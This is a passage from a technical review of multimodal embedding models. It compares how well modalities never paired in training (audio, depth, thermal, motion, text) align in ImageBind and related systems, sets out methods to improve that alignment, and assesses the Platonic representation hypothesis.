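| Modalities | Matching pairs | Wrong pairs | Margin | Right answer ranked first |
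|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text (ImageNet) | 0.288 | 0.089 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Audio and class names (AudioSet) | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Audio and captions (AudioCaps) | 0.214 | 0.025 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Thermal images and text (LLVIP) | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.02 | 68% |

The average cosine similarity between a thermal image and its correct label (0.076) is lower than that between a photograph and a randomly chosen label (0.089). A program that accepted every pair above 0.08 as a match would therefore accept a typical photograph with the wrong label and reject a typical thermal image with the correct one.

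The figures for wrong pairs mostly reflect the modality gap. When all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine over every possible combination of a u with a v is exactly ū · v̄, the dot product of the two modalities' centres. It depends on where the two regions lie and has nothing to do with which inputs match. Subtracting it from the mean for matching pairs leaves

margin = (1/n) Σ_i (u_i − ū) · (v_i − v̄)

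This is the part of the similarity that comes from matching. Every pair of modalities has its own value of ū · v̄, so a raw cosine of 0.1 can be a good score for audio with text and a poor one for images with text. (The thermal row fits the formula only loosely, because with two classes each wrong label was always the opposite one.)

The margin alone doesn't predict accuracy. AudioCaps has nearly twice the margin of AudioSet but lower accuracy. The thermal margin is the smallest of the four, yet its accuracy is the highest, because the correct label has to outscore only one wrong label. Scores also vary between examples. The thermal similarities have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, as large as the margin or larger, and the model gets about a third of the images wrong. The correct candidate ranks first only if it outscores the best wrong one, and an average over wrong candidates can't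 show whether it does. Averages are still useful for judging attacks, since a perturbed image that reaches 0.3 with a false caption matches it as well as a genuine image would.

The format of the input text can shift the cosines just as much. Tonmoy and colleagues fed random captions to the language model behind their system. The average cosine between captions was 0.946 with plain text and between 0.61 and 0.64 with the chat format the model was built for. The format also affected retrieval. One version of their model had a Recall@10 of 62.6% on AudioCaps with the chat format and 37.0% without it. *e5-omni* (2026) notes that some modalities produce sharply separated similarity scores and others flat ones, so one scale doesn't suit them all.

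Neither test detects the bias towards the query's own modality in mixed searches, because all the candidates in a standard test belong to one modality. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) introduces MixBench, a benchmark for such searches. *Fill the Gap* (2025) measures the bias by estimating how often the top result has the same modality as the query. A model with high Recall@K can still do badly on MixBench or on this measure of bias.

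### Is chance the right comparison?

Thermal images and depth maps are images, so an ordinary image encoder can process them without new training. Girdhar and colleagues write that they used CLIP directly as a baseline for both, but their table gives figures only for depth. Zhu and colleagues later reported that plain OpenCLIP distinguished people from background in LLVIP's thermal images 82.2% of the time, compared with ImageBind's emergent score of 63.4%.

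The two figures don't come from identical tests. Zhu and colleagues cut their own 15,576 crops from the LLVIP images, while Girdhar and colleagues used 15,809. The OpenCLIP model was also smaller than ImageBind's. These differences would have to have a very large effect to explain a 19-point gap on a two-way choice. If the gap is real, ImageBind's thermal encoder is worse at this task than the image encoder it was trained to match.

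This may be because ImageBind's thermal encoder learned by matching the embeddings of LLVIP's ordinary photographs, which show streets at night. Zhu and colleagues also found that their model recognised people in such dark photographs only 62.4% of the time. The thermal encoder may therefore have learned to represent a pedestrian who is clearly visible in a thermal image as the image encoder represents a murky street. Xie and colleagues raise the emergent score to 73.7%, still below the OpenCLIP baseline in their table. *CodeBind* (2026) reports a gain of 32.1 points over ImageBind in the same data setting, enough to pass that baseline.

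ImageBind beats the simple baseline on depth, but by less than the comparison with chance suggests. OpenCLIP, given the depth maps as greyscale pictures, scores 41.9% on NYU, compared with 54.0% for ImageBind and 10% for chance. So without training on depth, OpenCLIP achieves about 73% of ImageBind's advantage over chance. On SUN, where OpenCLIP scores 25.4% and ImageBind 35.1%, the share is about 67%.

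Audio and motion readings are better evidence of emergent alignment. A spectrogram of barking doesn't look like a dog, so an image encoder has no obvious way to get the right answer from appearance alone.

### How far "never paired" holds

In these studies, "never paired" describes the examples the developers used in their own training. The term is less informative about what the components had learned before or where the test data came from.

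The captioned web images used to train ImageBind's frozen encoders probably included some thermal images or depth maps, with captions saying what they showed. Captions also mention sounds, as in "a barking dog". The text encoder had therefore already learned something about the other modalities before ImageBind's own training, though not from audio-text pairs.

Several of ImageBind's tests also share a source with its training data. The SUN and LLVIP tests use held-out parts of the collections that supplied the depth and thermal training pairs, so the scenes and cameras are familiar even though the text is new. AudioCaps consists of clips from AudioSet, so the audio encoder may have trained on some of the test recordings paired with their video frames. For Ego4D, Girdhar and colleagues randomly divided five-second clips into training and test sets and gave each clip the label of its whole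 video. If clips from the same video ended up in both sets, the model was tested on people and rooms that were also in its training data. ESC-50 and Clotho are cleaner tests because neither was used in training.

Models trained on audio-text pairs also have overlap between their training and test data, which can make the lack of pairs seem to hurt other models more than it does. Tonmoy and colleagues cite a measurement that WavCaps, a popular collection of captioned audio, contains 61% of the recordings in Clotho's test set. Class lists and captions can overlap as well. AudioCLIP trained on AudioSet's class names, so its 28.4 mAP on AudioSet is not a zero-shot result. Zhu and colleagues gathered training videos with search terms taken from existing datasets, including MSR-VTT, on which they later tested their model.

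Unpaired modalities can also be connected through the origins of their encoders and data. Zhu and colleagues trained LanguageBind with text as the anchor, never comparing a photograph with a depth map. However, its depth encoder began as a copy of OpenCLIP's image encoder, and a separate model generated the training depth maps from video frames. Given a photograph from NYU, LanguageBind ranked the right depth map first 17.9% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the depth encoder's origin rather than from text.

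Tonmoy and colleagues were stricter and removed every clip in their test sets from their training data. They also froze the image-text model, so its image-text scores stayed the same while better audio training raised audio-to-image Recall@10 from 36.8% to 41.8%. The improvement can only have come from the audio embeddings. However, their audio encoder came from Qwen2.5-Omni, whose developers had already trained it to provide input to a language model of the same family. Outsiders can't check what commercial models were trained on. Gemini Embedding 2 scored 31.2% on the same audio-to-image test, but Google hasn't disclosed its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that score is emergent.

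### Tests without text

Girdhar and colleagues report scores for only four of ImageBind's ten unpaired combinations, and all four include text. For the other six, which link audio, depth, thermal images and motion readings with one another, they offer at most selected examples, such as depth maps retrieved with a sound.

Later benchmarks only partly fill the gap. LanguageBind's non-text tests match ordinary images with audio, thermal images or depth maps. The audio and thermal tests used a random tenth of the data, which makes the right answer easier to find. *TextME* (2026) tests retrieval between non-text modalities after training only on text descriptions. *EBind* (2025) includes EShot, a classification benchmark that links audio with 3D point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points in space). Three versions of the EBind model scored 57%, 64% and 57% on it. EShot tests an unusual pair,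 but its scores measure emergent alignment only if the model's training data contained no matched audio and point clouds.

Evaluations still notably omit audio paired with depth. Xie and colleagues name it as an example of a weakly connected pair, but their main results cover only pairs that include text or ordinary images. Testing this pair requires matched audio and depth data, which was too hard to collect for training. Researchers could generate depth maps from video frames, as Zhu and colleagues did for training, and match them with the soundtrack, but the scores would then depend partly on the quality of the generated maps.

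## Which unpaired modalities align poorly, and how can they be improved?

Most pairs of modalities align better in a model trained on that pair. LanguageBind trained on sound with text and ImageBind on sound with images, and each does better than the other on the pair it trained on. Xie and colleagues list both models' scores on the same tests, which gives a rough idea of how much worse two modalities align when a model hasn't trained on them as a pair.

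| Test | ImageBind (image anchor) | LanguageBind (text anchor) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming sounds, ESC-50 | 66.9% (emergent) | 91.8% (trained) |
| Naming sounds, VGGSound | 27.8% (emergent) | 28.9% (trained) |
| Naming rooms from depth maps, NYU | 54.0% (emergent) | 65.1% (trained) |
| Image to sound, AVE, Recall@1 | 36.9% (trained) | 10.6% (emergent) |
| Image to sound, VGGSound, Recall@1 | 28.7% (trained) | 10.0% (emergent) |
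| Image to thermal image, LLVIP, Recall@1 | 26.3% (trained) | 7.5% (emergent) |
| Image to depth map, NYU, Recall@1 | 34.7% (trained) | 17.9% (emergent) |

The model trained on the pair scores higher in every row, by 1 to 26 points. Pairing can't explain the whole difference, because the two models also have different encoders and training data. On VGGSound, LanguageBind is barely ahead at naming sounds but almost 19 points behind at matching them with images.

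### The weakest pairs

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hub-Spectral Activation of Latent Multimodal Knowledge*, tested all of ImageBind's ten unpaired combinations except text with depth. They included sound with depth, which earlier evaluations had left out. The table gives Recall@10, averaged over both search directions. The middle column uses plain cosine similarity, and the last column uses small networks trained on top of the frozen embeddings with real pairs of the two modalities.

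| Unpaired modalities | Plain cosine | After training on real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Text and thermal | 7.7% | 74.7% |
| Thermal and motion | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Depth and motion | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Audio and depth | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Audio and motion | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Audio and thermal | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Text and motion | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Depth and thermal | 0.3% | 15.8% |

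The tests have different numbers of candidates, so only figures in the same row can be compared. Even so, text with audio, the usual example of emergent alignment, is clearly not typical.

Unlike most of the other pairs, text with thermal images fails because plain cosine similarity misses nearly all of the useful information in the embeddings. The small networks reached 74.7% with the encoders frozen, so they could only have used information that the embeddings already contained. Depth with thermal images shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

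In the other weak rows, real pairs helped much less. The encoders may have discarded what the two modalities share, or the test data may be too unlike the training data. For instance, the thermal-motion test uses aerial recordings, but ImageBind learned about motion from first-person video.

Changing the anchor doesn't help the worst pairs. On the same recordings, LanguageBind scores 1.9% for sound with depth and 2.1% for sound with thermal images. Its best unpaired combination, images with video, reaches 96.5%, which is unsurprising because a video is a series of images.

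### What ImageBind's training settings change

Girdhar and colleagues varied ImageBind's training to see what affects the emergent scores. With the largest image encoder they tried, scores were 7 points higher on depth maps and 4 points higher on sounds than with the smallest, even though the depth and audio encoders stayed the same size. A better anchor therefore seems to improve alignment between the other modalities. However, each image encoder came with its own text encoder, so some of the gain may come from better text embeddings.

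Distorting the training images had a much larger effect. Image models often learn from randomly altered pictures, which makes them less sensitive to irrelevant detail. When Girdhar and colleagues strongly distorted the video frames, accuracy on ESC-50 fell from 56.7% to 22.6%. Both figures are below the published 66.9% because these experiments used smaller encoders. The researchers suggest that matching a sound to a heavily distorted frame is too hard. The same distortions helped with depth, where training pairs were scarce and variety was more valuable.

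The best temperature and batch size also differed between modalities, so the final model uses different settings for different modalities. Taking the sound and the frames from the same moment of the video helped too. All of these settings affect how well sounds or depth maps match words, even though none of them involves text.

### When the two sets of pairs come from different places

An anchor modality connects two others through two datasets, which may have little in common. When images link audio to text, for example, the video frames that accompany sounds may look unlike the photographs that accompany captions. The audio encoder then learns to match a different part of the image space from the one the captions describe.

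Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BrokenBind* with two video collections. They took sound-video pairs from AVE and video-text pairs from MSR-VTT, then had the model match sounds with texts from MSR-VTT. ImageBind scored 11.4 mAP. Ordinary fine-tuning on both collections raised the score only to 12.4, and they attribute the small gain to the mismatch between the collections.

Their own method reached 35.3 by estimating the embeddings that each collection lacks. To estimate a text embedding for an AVE clip, the method writes the clip's visual embedding as a weighted sum of visual embeddings from MSR-VTT. It then applies the same weights to the texts that belong to those MSR-VTT videos:

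T̃ = V₁ V₂⁺ T₂

- V₁ contains the visual embeddings of a batch of AVE clips, one per row.
- V₂ and T₂ contain the visual and text embeddings of a batch from MSR-VTT.
- V₂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V₂, which supplies the weights.
- T̃ contains the estimated text embeddings for the AVE clips.

The weights can be negative or greater than 1, so an estimate need not lie between the existing texts. The method makes a second estimate from the relationship between video and text within MSR-VTT, and training penalises any difference between the two estimates. Contrastive training then treats each estimated text as a match for the AVE clip's picture and sound. The model therefore compares sounds with texts during training, though the texts are only estimates.

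Sometimes no modality is common to all the data, so a third dataset has to supply the link. In one such test, which matched depth maps with text, ordinary fine-tuning lowered ImageBind's score from 13.5 to 12.6, while the new method raised it to 27.2. Huang and colleagues found smaller gains for touch, a rarer modality. In a model built for touch, the score for matching touch readings with text rose from 15.2 to 28.5.

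The poor results of ordinary fine-tuning fit the idea that mismatched datasets weaken the link, but they don't prove it. The new method corrects for the mismatch and adds sound-text comparisons that fine-tuning lacks. Either change could explain much of the gain.

### What a single anchor leaves out

Even with perfectly matched datasets, an anchor can only pass on information it contains, and earlier theorems put an upper limit on how well anything can align with it. An image anchor misses the speech in a video, for example. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, compares the picture and sound of the same videos across 14 models. The two matched worst on YouCook2, a collection of narrated cooking videos. Adding the soundtrack to the picture also improved results on YouCook2, by 0.056 on average, probably because the narrator says things that the frames don't show.

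In 2024, Jeong and colleagues proposed CentroBind, which replaces the fixed anchor with the mean of all available embeddings of an example, such as those of the picture, sound and words of one clip. It trains every encoder to match that mean. This should make the result depend less on one modality and capture what the other modalities share with one another. It should also give encoders a reason to keep information that only their own modality contains, which a fixed anchor does not.

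A poor choice of anchor can cause such a loss. In an experiment with four artificial modalities, using the least informative one as the anchor made the most informative one's embeddings less accurate than they were before alignment.

The results on real data are mixed. Jeong and colleagues used MUStARD, a set of 690 television clips with video, audio and text, to compare CentroBind with a version anchored to text. In that version, audio and video are the unpaired modalities. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct match first.

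| Search | Text anchor | CentroBind |
|---|---|---|
| Audio to video (unpaired) | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Video to audio (unpaired) | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Audio to text | 7.7% | 23.3% |
| Text to video | 81.2% | 59.1% |

The average anchor barely changed the unpaired combination, which it should have helped most. It tripled the score from audio to text but lowered the score from text to video by 22 points. CentroBind did raise accuracy from 25.5% to 32.6% in a different test, in which a classifier trained to recognise speakers from video embeddings had to recognise them from audio embeddings.

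The method also requires examples that contain several modalities at once. Averaging a clip's video, audio and text trains audio and video together, so they are now paired in training. When each dataset contains only two modalities, each average covers only those two, so modalities that never share a dataset are still not trained together.

### Training on predicted embeddings

EmergentBridge, the method of Xie and colleagues, strengthens an unpaired combination by using pairs that are already plentiful. To improve the link between sound and text in ImageBind, it works as follows:

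1. A small network learns to predict a caption's embedding from the embedding of its image. It trains on captioned photographs from ImageNet, and the image and text encoders stay frozen.
2. For each video frame in the audio training data, this network predicts the embedding that a caption would have had. The prediction serves as a stand-in for a real caption.
3. The audio encoder trains to match each sound with both its frame and the stand-in.

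The stand-ins are imperfect, and the pull towards them can work against the pull towards the images. EmergentBridge therefore restricts the second pull to directions at right angles to the first. Let x be the sound's embedding and c the image's, both of length 1. Before comparing the sound with the stand-in, the method removes the part of x that points along c and rescales the rest to length 1:

T(x) = (x − (x · c) c) / ‖x − (x · c) c‖

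The total loss is the InfoNCE loss between sounds and images plus λ times the InfoNCE loss between T(x) and the stand-ins. Values of λ near 1 usually worked best.

For example, take an image at (1, 0, 0), a stand-in caption at (0.3, 0, 0.954) and a sound at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The sound has a cosine of 0.6 with the image and 0.18 with the caption. If an unrestricted pull towards the caption runs to convergence, the sound ends up exactly where the caption is, and its cosine with the image drops to 0.3. The restricted pull can change only the last two coordinates, so at convergence the sound is at (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its cosine with the image is still 0.6, and its cosine with the caption rises to 0.94.

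Xie and colleagues give a theorem that, for λ below a certain limit, a small training step won't weaken the match between a sound and its own image. The theorem leaves out the effect of the non-matching images in the batch. Unlike in the example, the same network weights affect every coordinate in real training, so two pulls at right angles in the embedding space may still require conflicting changes to the weights.

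In practice, the method improved all of ImageBind's emergent scores that they tested, including these:

| Test | ImageBind | EmergentBridge |
|---|---|---|
| NYU (depth) | 54.0% | 70.1% |
| SUN (depth) | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| VGGSound | 27.8% | 36.3% |
| AudioSet | 17.6 mAP | 25.4 mAP |
| ESC-50 | 66.9% | 68.4% |
| Clotho, Recall@10 | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| AudioCaps, Recall@10 | 42.3% | 49.2% |

These gains are unlikely to come merely from extra training. In a control experiment, Xie and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with slightly noisy copies of the image embeddings. The scores were 50.2% on NYU and 23.7% on VGGSound, both lower than ImageBind's own, so the content of the predicted captions evidently matters. The best predictor was a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step into an embedding. An ordinary network that predicts the embedding in one step reached 67.2%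 on NYU and 30.7% on VGGSound.

The method also works with a text anchor, where the stand-ins are predicted image embeddings. It raised LanguageBind's image-to-sound Recall@1 from 10.6% to 15.1% on AVE and from 10.0% to 15.1% on VGGSound. Those scores are still at most about half of what ImageBind reaches by training on paired images and sounds.

To test the restriction, Xie and colleagues removed it and let the audio encoder follow the stand-ins directly. In the version built on LanguageBind, accuracy on ESC-50 fell from 92.0% to 72.3%. But sound and text are a trained pair in LanguageBind, and all the other scores in this comparison are also for trained pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the restriction protects existing links, but not how much it adds to the emergent ones.

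### Joining spaces that already exist

Another option is to connect models that are already trained. C-MCR (2023) links two separate embedding spaces through a modality they share. For example, it can use text to connect CLIP's images with CLAP's sounds. Ex-MCR extends the idea to more spaces. FreeBind and OmniBind start from a broad model such as ImageBind and add specialised ones, like CLAP for sound or ULIP for 3D shapes.

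Such methods change which pair is emergent. In the retrieval scores that Xie and colleagues compiled, C-MCR has a Recall@1 of 15.8% on AudioCaps, well above ImageBind's 9.3% and EmergentBridge's 10.1%. But C-MCR's sound embeddings may come from CLAP, a model trained on sounds with captions. In that case, the untrained pair is sound and images, which AudioCaps scores don't measure.

Mismatched data is a problem here too. Xie and colleagues tried a version of C-MCR as the predictor in their method. It stored embeddings of ImageNet photographs and their captions, and predicted a new image's caption embedding by averaging the stored caption embeddings, weighted by how closely their photographs resembled the image. On the indoor scenes of SUN, it made almost the same prediction for every image. Xie and colleagues think the stored photographs, mostly of single objects, were all about equally unlike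 the scenes, so every caption got roughly the same weight.

### Changing the comparison instead of the encoder

The high score for text and thermal images after training on real pairs suggests that the embeddings may already contain the shared information. If so, a better way of comparing them may be enough to improve alignment. Guo and colleagues developed such a comparison, called Hub-Spectral Activation (HSA), which leaves every encoder unchanged and needs no pairs of the two modalities being compared.

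Cosine similarity only multiplies entries in the same position. Suppose the first entry of the sound embeddings rises and falls with the third entry of the image embeddings, which rises and falls with the second entry of the text embeddings. Sound and text then share information, but cosine similarity never multiplies together the two entries that contain it.

HSA finds these connections from two sets of pairs, sounds with images and images with texts:

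K = Σ_AH Σ_HH⁻¹ Σ_HB

Here A stands for sound, H for images (the anchor, or "hub") and B for text. Σ_AH records how each entry of the sound embeddings varies with each entry of the image embeddings, and Σ_HB does the same for images and text. Σ_HH⁻¹ corrects for entries of the image embeddings that vary together. The result, K, estimates how sound and text vary together, using only their linear relationships with images. HSA then breaks K down into pairs of directions, one in the sound embeddings and one in the text embeddings. A candidate scores highly if it agrees with the query along these pairs, and more strongly connected pairs count for more. A further term separates candidates that still look alike.

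The table gives mean Recall@10 over nine unpaired combinations in ImageBind and ten in LanguageBind. Ridge regression uses the same two sets of pairs to convert both modalities into the anchor's embeddings before comparing them.

| Comparison | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Ridge regression | 23.4% | 24.5% |
| HSA | 24.9% | 36.8% |
| Networks trained on real pairs | 23.0% | 39.2% |

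For text and thermal images, HSA raised ImageBind's score from 7.7% to 74.9%, about the same as networks trained on real pairs. HSA also beat those networks on several other combinations, so their scores are not an upper limit. The networks were small and trained briefly.

For ImageBind, ridge regression supplies 12.6 of the 14.1 points of improvement, so most of the gain doesn't require HSA. Both methods have an advantage over plain cosine similarity because they adjust to new data from the collections used for testing. For LanguageBind, ridge regression gives no improvement on average, while HSA's more elaborate comparison adds almost 12 points.

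Two further experiments show where the information comes from. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the images in either set of pairs, so that they no longer matched their sounds or texts, mean Recall@10 over both models fell from 31.2% to below 5%. When they took the two sets of pairs from separate halves of the data, so that no image appeared in both, HSA kept 90% of the improvement it made with the same amount of data from a single half. The two links evidently don't need to share individual images. But both halves came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that links between different collections are weak.

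HSA and EmergentBridge suit different situations. EmergentBridge requires training an encoder, but its embeddings work with ordinary cosine similarity, so existing search software needs no changes. HSA takes about 6.5 seconds to fit and never alters the stored embeddings, but it needs its own scoring formula and a separate fit for each combination of modalities. It also can't recover anything the anchor doesn't capture. Guo and colleagues didn't include EmergentBridge in their comparison, so there is no direct evidence on which works better.

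### What current models pair directly

ImageBind depends on recordings in which two modalities occur together, but newer models often generate one half of each pair. For Omni-Embed-Mini, Kurpath and colleagues used a large model, Qwen3-Omni, to write detailed captions for about 228,000 recordings, pictures, videos and page scans. A frozen text model turns each caption into an embedding, and the rest of the system learns to give the original item the same embedding.

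Text is therefore part of every trained pair. With six kinds of input, the model has five trained pairs and ten unpaired ones, as in ImageBind. Some of the unpaired ones are easier to align because their inputs share encoders. Images, video and page scans go through one vision encoder, and speech and other sounds go through the same two audio encoders. The six pairs that combine sound with something visual depend most on the text anchor.

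The training loss could also help these combinations. Like ImageBind, Omni-Embed-Mini uses a contrastive loss, but it adds a second term:

1 − cos(item, caption)

Unlike InfoNCE, this term rewards a high cosine in itself, and it reaches zero only when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If a sound and a picture were both close enough to the same caption, the triangle inequality would guarantee that they were also close to each other. ImageBind's cosines are too low to provide that guarantee.

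The alignment then depends on what the captions mention. Compared with the shorter captions that came with the data, Kurpath and colleagues' detailed captions raised the average score on video tasks from 4.7 to 18.8 and the score on image tasks by 8.6 points, but the score on audio tasks by only 2.7. They acknowledge that some things, such as complex sound textures and precise timing, are hard to put into words. And because a single model wrote all the captions, anything it regularly leaves out is missing from the captions for every modality.

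Freezing the text model can help or hurt the other modalities, depending on the system. In the smaller model, letting training adjust the text model improved every other modality, including video by 5.7 points, but lowered text search by 3.1 points. In the larger model, the same change made every modality worse.

Alibaba's *Ovis-Embedding* uses a single network, taken from the multimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni, to process text, images, video and sound together, without a separate anchor. The network's final internal state serves as the embedding. The training data pair sounds only with text (category names, descriptions and transcripts) and pair video clips with text queries.

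Two features of this model's training make it hard to call sound and images an unpaired combination. First, Qwen2.5-Omni had learned to process video together with its soundtrack before the embedding training began, and the Ovis team chose it because it already aligned the modalities. Second, the first stage of embedding training mixes all modalities in each batch, so a sound can have images among its wrong answers. The model then learns directly that certain sounds and images don't match, even without an example of a sound and an image that do. Mixed batches have a drawback, since a model can reject many wrong answers just by recognising their modality. In the next stage, each batch comes from a single dataset, which removes that shortcut.

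For a model like this, a list of the pairs used in embedding training isn't enough to tell whether a link is emergent. If the model matches a bark with a photograph of a dog, the connection may come from text, the earlier training on video, or both. Omni-Embed-Mini's training pairs are easier to trace, but its unpaired combinations are largely untested. Kurpath and colleagues note that no existing benchmark covers searches between every combination of its six input types.

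## Can encoders line up without any paired data?

All the models described so far connect their modalities through paired data, even if no pair joins the two modalities of interest. Encoders trained separately, such as one on photographs and one on text, have no such link, so the cosine between a photograph's embedding and a caption's has no meaning. The two embeddings may not even have the same number of entries.

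The geometry inside each space can match. If photographs of dogs are close to those of wolves and far from those of bridges, sentences about the three may be arranged in the same way. With enough agreement, software could work out how to align one space with the other.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this agreement grows as models improve. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on different data and modalities converge on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and texts.

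The main evidence comes from captioned pictures on Wikipedia. For each picture, Huh and colleagues listed the k nearest pictures according to a vision model, and the k nearest captions according to a language model. They then counted the items on both lists:

mutual k-NN score = average of (shared neighbours / k)

The pairs serve only to measure alignment, since neither model was trained on them. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks resembled each other more.

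However, the score between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours in lists of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours with 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference.

They also give a proof for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Contrastive training on pictures alone, with events close together in time as the matching pairs, then leads to

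f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. It has the same value for the pictures of two events as for the sentences about them, so the two encoders end up with the same geometry. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one, since a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that alignment with vision models was better when captions were more detailed.

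### Objections since 2024

Some of the early evidence used another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let K_ij be the similarity between images i and j, and L_ij the similarity between their captions, both after centring. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

This measure is the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. It is 1 if the spaces differ only by rotation and scale.

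*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores without agreeing more. When the sample is small, embeddings with more dimensions raise CKA even between unrelated data. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling typically produces.

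Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 combinations of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while mutual k-NN's stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, which can be a fairly loose group. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison to millions of items. According to *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, agreement on a fixed number of neighbours drops substantially at that scale, but agreement on the nearest 1% is stable. The agreement between vision and language models seems to be about which items are broadly similar, and much less about which are the closest matches.

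One philosophical objection is to the hypothesis's claim about reality. Suppose part of a network responds both to dogs and to the lawns they often stand on. We can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents dogs, lawns or either, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures used to support the hypothesis can't resolve this problem, so two models might agree because both learned the same coincidence. That would weaken the claim about reality, but a shared coincidence could still help software match pictures with captions.

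### Varying what two modalities share

If agreement comes from a common reality, it should weaken when each modality records different parts of that reality. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial data in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. The two modalities shared some features, and each had others of its own. The label to predict always depended on the same number of features, but the researchers varied how many of those were unique to one modality. They also passed the second modality through a scrambling network of varying depth, which changed its form without losing information. They then trained separate encoders and compared them with CKA.

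The highest alignment the encoders could reach fell as the label depended more on features unique to one modality. Deeper encoders could undo the scrambling and restore alignment when the modalities shared most of the relevant information, but not when much of it was unique.

Alignment also stopped predicting performance as the share of unique information grew. With fully shared information, better-aligned encoders were more accurate, but the typical correlation between alignment and accuracy then fell towards zero and was negative in some runs. Deeper encoders remained more accurate throughout, so models can improve without converging.

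Results on real data were similar. For images of digits and recordings of spoken digits, which carry nearly the same information, the correlations between alignment and accuracy were 0.94 and 0.97. On MOSEI, a video dataset for recognising emotions, all six correlations were negative, from −0.15 to −0.37. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also deleted characters from Wikipedia captions and replaced pixels in the pictures with noise, and alignment again fell. That test is less convincing, because damaging a caption removes shared information without adding anything unique.

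### Laying one space over another

Similar geometry is only useful for matching if software can find the right overlay. GeoWarP, the method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, does so from two unpaired collections of embeddings:

1. It draws up to 10,000 embeddings from each space and sorts each sample into 30 clusters.
2. It matches the clusters one to one so that CKA between the two sets of cluster centres is as high as possible. This needs only similarities within each space, so the spaces don't have to share coordinates.
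3. It repeats both steps 30 times with new samples and averages the results into a rough map.
4. It uses the map to guess which images and captions belong together, then computes the rotation that best fits those guesses. It alternates between guessing and fitting 100 times.

The researchers tested seven vision models and three language models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, training on images from one half and captions from the other. Their score, FOSCTTM, is the share of candidates ranked above the true match, with 0.5 as chance. GeoWarP averaged 0.154. With 40,504 test images, that means about 6,200 wrong captions ranked above the right one, compared with about 24 for CLIP. But the aligned models often identified an image's general subject, choosing the right one of ten categories for 47.4% of images on average. With captions from a different collection, the average FOSCTTM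 was 0.236.

One of the language models, MPNet, had trained on sentence pairs that include COCO captions. If two captions of one photograph count as a matching pair, photographs have helped to shape its text space. Balestriero and LeCun avoid MPNet for a similar reason. Because of this overlap, the GeoWarP team repeated an image-generation test with Contriever, a text encoder that never trained on COCO. They used each caption to write questions about the generated picture, then had a model answer them. It answered 42% correctly with Contriever and 55% with MPNet, compared with about 25% for an arbitrary map. Some of the alignment evidently doesn't depend on COCO captions.

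The method also worked on some scientific data. Across 14 combinations, eight of which are in the table, CKA explained 69% of the variance in FOSCTTM.

| Combination | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Two text encoders | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and open DNA regions in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
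| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Tissue images and CT scans | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Galaxy images and their spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

CKA predicts alignment less reliably than the 69% suggests. At a CKA of 0.62, brain scans aligned almost perfectly, but tissue and gene activity aligned poorly. The figure also rests on only 14 combinations, and some of the easiest, such as two text encoders, involve only one modality. The clearest pattern is that all six combinations that scored close to chance had a CKA of 0.25 or lower.

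GeoWarP also failed on captions that should have been easy. Embedding text by averaging a language model's own elaboration of a caption worked well with COCO's short captions but not with long, detailed ones. A more basic limitation is that computing CKA requires matching pairs, so someone with no pairs can't yet tell in advance whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

None of this is necessary when one encoder can process both modalities. The image encoder DINOv2, applied to ordinary and thermal photographs of the same scenes, gave a FOSCTTM of 0.05 without a map. This is consistent with OpenCLIP's strong result on thermal images.

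### A system that needs ten pairs

A few pairs help a great deal. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than the best rival method's. Balestriero and LeCun's Platonic Reasoning system relies on a similarly small number of pairs to connect a frozen encoder, for example of physical simulations, to a text encoder trained only on text.

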